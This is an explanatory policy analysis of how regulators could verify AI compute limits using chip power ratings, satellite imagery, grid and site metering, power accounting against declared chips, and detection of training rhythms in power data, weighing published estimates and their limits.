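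New chips are released faster than most standards are developed. SPEC began work on the software behind SERT in 2009 and released the first version in 2013. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin, which debuted in MLPerf in September 2026, was up to 3.7 times as fast as the previous generation's GB300 rack, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. Software updates alone had made NVIDIA's systems up to 1.6 times as fast since the previous round, so an efficiency rating can go out of date even if the hardware stays the same.

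A test of maximum power would be easier to keep current than a test of efficiency. For their efficiency tests, SPEC and MLCommons have to agree on what counts as useful work and how to compare it across very different machines. A maximum-power test needs only a program heavy enough to push the chip to its limit, and faster software doesn't raise that limit. A regulator could let makers sell a new chip under a declared rating, then test it a few months later, once enough units were in use.

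## Metering electricity instead of relying on ratings

A regulator can measure how much electricity a site uses without relying on the chip maker or the site's operator. Utilities own the meters they use for billing, and a regulator could clamp its own meter around a site's supply cable. Power data can show that a large load exists, that it matches the chips an operator has declared, and that it rises and falls as it would during training, with the evidence getting weaker in that order. Converting watts into a number of chips still requires a figure for the power each chip uses, which usually starts from the maker's rating.

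### What satellites can see

Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The figure comes from a single test of a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognized every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. The test included no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real cut-off could be anywhere in that range, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones.

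Cooling equipment makes these sites recognizable. A 10 MW site needs rows of cooling towers, but its building covers only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the combination is unusual. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A 100 kW cluster fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

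Satellite images reveal less about a building's purpose. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists satellites alongside inspections and power monitoring. It describes satellite imagery as less precise than a visit but able to detect major differences between declared and actual sites.

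### How small a cluster grid data could reveal

Parshall asks whether electricity data could reveal a cluster of just 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would leave unregistered. The estimate of the cluster's power draw starts from NVIDIA's rating:

1. Two servers with eight H100s each have a combined rating of 20.4 kW.
2. Heavy training draws about 80 per cent of the rating, or about 16 kW.
3. Cooling adds another 60 per cent, which brings the total to about 26 kW.

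The cooling allowance is the least certain of these figures. Parshall gives a range of 30 to 110 per cent, which would put the total between 21 and 34 kW. The chips' own ratings add up to only 11.2 kW. The MIRI draft uses the chip rating when it compares one H100, at 700 W, to an average American home. Parshall puts the average home at about 1.2 kW and an H100, with its share of the server and cooling, at about 1.6 kW.

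Newer chips make the task harder. A single air-cooled server with eight B200s has slightly more computing capacity than 16 H100s, but Parshall estimates that it would draw only about 18 kW, including cooling.

#### Clusters on their own meter

A load of 26 kW is about 20 times that of a typical American household, and the cluster would probably need a second air conditioner running all year. Parshall therefore rules out ordinary homes and looks at commercial buildings.

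If a cluster has its own meter, the readings are high and hardly vary. Analysts measure this steadiness with the load factor, which is average load divided by peak load. The load factor is typically about 0.5 for a business that closes at night and close to 1 for a cluster that trains around the clock. Most commercial meters in the United States already record use every hour or 15 minutes, which is frequent enough to calculate the load factor.

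Parshall estimates that 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kW. Few large buildings have such a steady load. Among 796 buildings with meter data and an average above 50 kW, only 6 had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. In a national computer model of commercial buildings, about 8 in 492,000 did. At the metered buildings' rate, that total would include about 3,700 such buildings, but inspectors could visit either number. However, the metered buildings weren't a representative sample. The analysis also leaves out equipment outside buildings, such as pumping stations, and includes few industrial sites, which often run day and night.

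Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic, since they expect a 100 kW cluster to blend in with millions of mid-sized commercial customers. "Millions" looks too high, because Parshall estimates that fewer than a million commercial buildings average 25 kW or more. A cluster on its own meter is probably much easier to find than Koopmanschap and Barten suggest.

Utilities have some experience with this kind of search. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, about a seventh of the load of a 16-chip cluster. In British Columbia, BC Hydro searched for cannabis growers who were stealing power. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kW. BC Hydro compared the power entering its lines with the total on its customers' meters, and cut annual theft by more than 80 per cent. That success is only partly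 relevant to AI, because a company that pays its electricity bill creates no gap between the two totals.

#### Looking further up the line

A utility could also look for clusters on its feeders, the lines that carry power from a substation to a group of customers. A typical feeder carries about 6 MW, so a 26 kW cluster is a small part of its load. The instruments can register the change when a cluster switches on, but ordinary changes in demand can be just as large. At a Caltech campus meter measuring a load of about 1 MW, Parshall found that other equipment caused jumps of 30 to 53 kW about once a day.

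Subtracting the readings of meters further down the line removed much of this variation. The remainder typically varied by 3.6 to 5.3 kW, well below 26 kW. But the largest ordinary jump each day was 19 to 24 kW when averaged over one or two minutes, so the margin is thin. The campus meters take a reading every second, whereas most customers' meters take readings much less often, and Parshall hasn't yet tried the method on a utility's feeder.

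#### Clusters inside larger sites

A cluster behind the meter of a factory or hospital is much harder to find. Parshall assumes that inspectors would notice one that used at least 20 per cent of its host's power and would miss anything smaller. Under that assumption, a 16-chip cluster could go unnoticed at about 235,000 sites in the United States. Electricity data can narrow the search to those sites, but inspectors would have to choose which ones to visit at random.

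The chance that they miss every cluster is approximately:

chance of missing all = (1 − share of sites inspected)^(number of clusters)

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 131 such clusters to finish within two years. If inspectors visited 2,650 sites a year, they would cover about 2.3 per cent of the 235,000 over those two years. The chance of missing all 131 clusters would be 0.977^131, or about 5 per cent.

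| Size of the training run | 16-chip clusters needed | Inspections a year for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | about 24,100 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | about 2,650 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | about 270 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

These numbers assume that screening catches every cluster above the 20 per cent threshold and that inspectors always find a cluster when they visit the right site. Parshall tested a very simple screen, which flagged any meter whose monthly energy use rose by at least 20 per cent for six months. It missed 17 to 26 per cent of the clusters it should have caught. Accounting for those misses roughly doubles the number of inspections, and so does assuming that inspectors find a cluster only half the time. With both corrections,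 a 10^26 run would require about 10,600 inspections a year, which still seems feasible. A 10^25 run would require about 96,000.

Whether a 95 per cent chance of detection is enough depends on the stakes. Parshall assumes that a rational operator will cheat if the chance of being caught is below gain / (gain + penalty). At 95 per cent, cheating is rational only if the expected gain is more than 19 times the penalty. A company or government that expected an enormous advantage from a more powerful AI system might believe the gain was that large.

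### Checking a meter against declared chips

For a known site, a regulator can compare the meter reading with the power that the declared chips should use. Scher and Thiergart call this power accounting. The calculation is:

expected power = declared servers × rated power × measured ratio × PUE

The measured ratio is the share of rated power that servers draw in practice. Suppose an operator declares 1,000 H100 servers, which hold 8,000 chips, and says that all of them are training. With a ratio of 76 per cent and a PUE of 1.2, the site should draw:

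1,000 × 10.2 kW × 0.76 × 1.2 = 9.3 MW

None of these inputs is exact. Newkirk and colleagues' power formula was off by about 11 per cent on average, so this calculation assumes the same error for the ratio. It also assumes an error of 5 per cent for the PUE, since cooling depends on the weather, and 0.5 per cent for the meter. If these errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 12 per cent. Any reading between 8.2 and 10.4 MW would then be consistent with the declaration.

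Each extra server would add about 9.3 kW at the meter. About 120 undeclared servers, with 970 chips, could therefore fit within the 1.1 MW between the expected figure and the top of the range. The next table shows how this number changes with what the regulator knows:

| How the regulator calculates expected power | Error | Undeclared H100s that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Full server rating, with no measured ratio | 32% too high | about 2,500 |
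| Measured ratio and estimated PUE, as above | 12% either way | about 970 |
| Details of the training run, plus a meter on the computing equipment alone | 5.4% either way | about 430 |
| Exact expected power, with only meter error left | 0.5% either way | about 40 |

The 5.4 per cent figure is the same formula's error on its test runs. Even the last row leaves room for more than twice the 16 chips in the MIRI draft.

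The 12 per cent range is also optimistic. It is based on an average error, so a fair number of honest operators would fall outside it. A regulator trying to avoid false accusations might need a range twice as wide, which would leave room for about 1,900 chips. The regulator would also have to know how busy the declared servers were, since an idle one draws only 1.86 kW.

Because the error is a percentage, the number of chips that could go unnoticed grows with the size of the site. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 12 per cent would be 12,000 chips. The 970 chips in the smaller example would need about ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation. The check can therefore rule out a large hidden training run at a modest site but not at one of the biggest.

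Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) similarly conclude in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that total energy use gives only a weak limit on the amount of computation if the operator is trying to hide some of it. In a companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), they derive a limit on how much computation an operator could hide given a record of power draw.

Meters are better at detecting changes than at confirming totals. Parshall compared two meters, each accurate to 0.5 per cent, on either side of a transformer at Caltech and found that after calibration they agreed to within about 0.02 per cent of the load. If inspectors counted the chips once and recorded the site's normal power draw, chips added later would be easier to notice than chips that were there from the start. Normal variation in the site's work would still limit how small an addition they could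 detect.

### Whether the load looks like training

A fast enough meter can detect the regular rise and fall in power use during training. When thousands of chips train one model, they all calculate at the same time, exchange their results, and then start the next step. They draw more power while calculating than while communicating. Kimpson and colleagues expect each cycle to take about a second in large training runs. Power use doesn't follow a steady cycle when a model is serving users, because requests start and finish at different times.

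The length of the cycle can drift during a run, for instance when one overheated chip holds up all the others. Tests that look for a single fixed frequency then often fail. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, one such test detected 98 per cent of runs with no drift but only 23 per cent with moderate drift. Their method divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures how strong each frequency is in each piece, and looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one piece to the next. Engineers developed this technique for sonar, and physicists use it to search for gravitational waves.

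The method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With a one-second average, detection fell to 32 per cent, because each reading covered about one full cycle and the high and low parts cancelled out. A meter that filters out fast changes before recording them needs to take about 3.4 readings a second.

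Ordinary billing meters don't record data this quickly. Parshall explains that they sample voltage and current thousands of times a second but usually store only the total for each 15 minutes. Some newer models can calculate power every second, but sending that data from every customer would overload most utilities' networks. A regulator would find it simpler to install a dedicated meter at each declared data centre.

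A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is high for continuous monitoring, because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings and an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues address this by combining the evidence from successive recordings. With this method, only 3 of 2,000 simulated innocent sites set off an alarm over a full day.

All of these results come from synthetic data. Kimpson and colleagues generated the training traces from a model that other researchers had based on published measurements. They built the model of ordinary AI use themselves and did not check it against real traces. They plan to repeat the study with real hardware.

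The real recordings Parshall used suggest that the one-second cycle isn't universal. In three jobs logged on 8 or 16 GPUs, power rose and fell every 10 to 16 seconds. Kimpson and colleagues' detector searches for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so the main cycle of all three jobs would fall outside its range. The range can be extended, but the detector would then need to analyse longer recordings. These were small jobs, and cycles in the largest training runs may well be closer to a second. Parshall could detect the slower cycles in real grid recordings, but how well this worked depended mostly on how the cluster was wired.

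Loads other than training can produce a similar rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues tested several classifiers on five simulated examples, including a scientific program with a repeating cycle, a power controller that switched on and off, and user requests that arrived at regular intervals. Every classifier labelled at least 97 per cent of these recordings as training. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask questions or send an inspector, not proof of a violation.

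The rhythm also doesn't reveal the size of a run. The detector will also respond to fine-tuning or small training runs that a law allows, and its output doesn't show whether a run has passed 10^25 FLOP. Operators can conceal training from a power meter, but the methods that worked best in Kimpson and colleagues' tests required much more computation to reach the same result.

### The place of power monitoring among other methods

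Scher and Thiergart's survey covers dozens of ways to check compliance with an AI treaty, several of which involve power. Besides power accounting, they suggest analysing the grid for large unexplained loads. They also mention a possible rule requiring registration of any data centre that uses more than 1 MW, enough to run about 1,000 H100s. The rule would cover thousands to tens of thousands of data centres.

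They think power draw alone is too easy to disguise to show what a chip is doing. They propose giving inspectors temporary access to the operator's code, so they can confirm that the chips are running an approved program while recording the power draw. Afterwards, the inspectors would monitor only the power draw and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed. This approach doesn't depend on the maker's rating, because it compares new readings with the site's own past readings. But a major software update could change the pattern and require another visit.

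Power data is most reliable for confirming that chips are switched off. If a treaty required a data centre to shut down, inspectors could check that it was drawing almost no power, as long as they knew about any backup generators. They would not need a rating or a model of how training uses electricity.

Scher and Thiergart recommend finding hidden chips by tracking them from the factory onwards. A developer could divide a run of 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each data centre would draw about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 American homes, and they think a government could hide loads of that size. A search based on power would also turn up many irrelevant sites, because more than 80 per cent of data centre electricity goes to non-AI computing.

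Parshall is more hopeful about power data than Scher and Thiergart, mainly because of a different assumption about who is hiding the chips. Scher and Thiergart consider a government that may control the utilities and their records, while Parshall considers private companies within one country, where the regulator can trust the grid's meters. Both conclusions can be right, in which case grid monitoring suits domestic law better than a treaty between rivals.

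### Objections and possible replies

Electricity records can reveal a lot about a customer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has sued over Sacramento's practice of passing customers' usage data to the police. A search for AI clusters could be less intrusive, because even a 16-chip cluster uses so much power that the regulator could exclude homes. Parshall notes that American law also gives commercial customers less protection from searches than it gives households.

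A company could still object that a fast power recording shows competitors or officials when the company is training a model. But most alternatives would reveal more. An inspector who reads the operator's code may see details of the model itself, which Scher and Thiergart describe as some of the most sensitive information a country or company could have.

On-site generation is a more serious problem. A grid meter doesn't record power that a site generates itself, and Parshall leaves this problem for future work. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that policies encouraging data centres to supply their own power could make on-site generation common. At a declared site, the regulator could install the meter where power enters the computing hall, so that it counts electricity from every source. Large undeclared generators leave other traces. In the United States, for example, industrial plants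 report their generation every month, and grid operators meter any surplus they sell. None of this would help much with a small, undeclared cluster that never connects to the grid.

Many data centres also run AI chips alongside ordinary servers, and one meter for the whole building can't measure their power use separately. Scher and Thiergart warn that mixing old and new chips also makes power accounting difficult. A separate meter for each hall or row of racks would help if the operator kept the AI chips together. Scher and Thiergart also favour keeping AI chips apart from other computing so that an emergency shutdown would not interrupt unrelated services.
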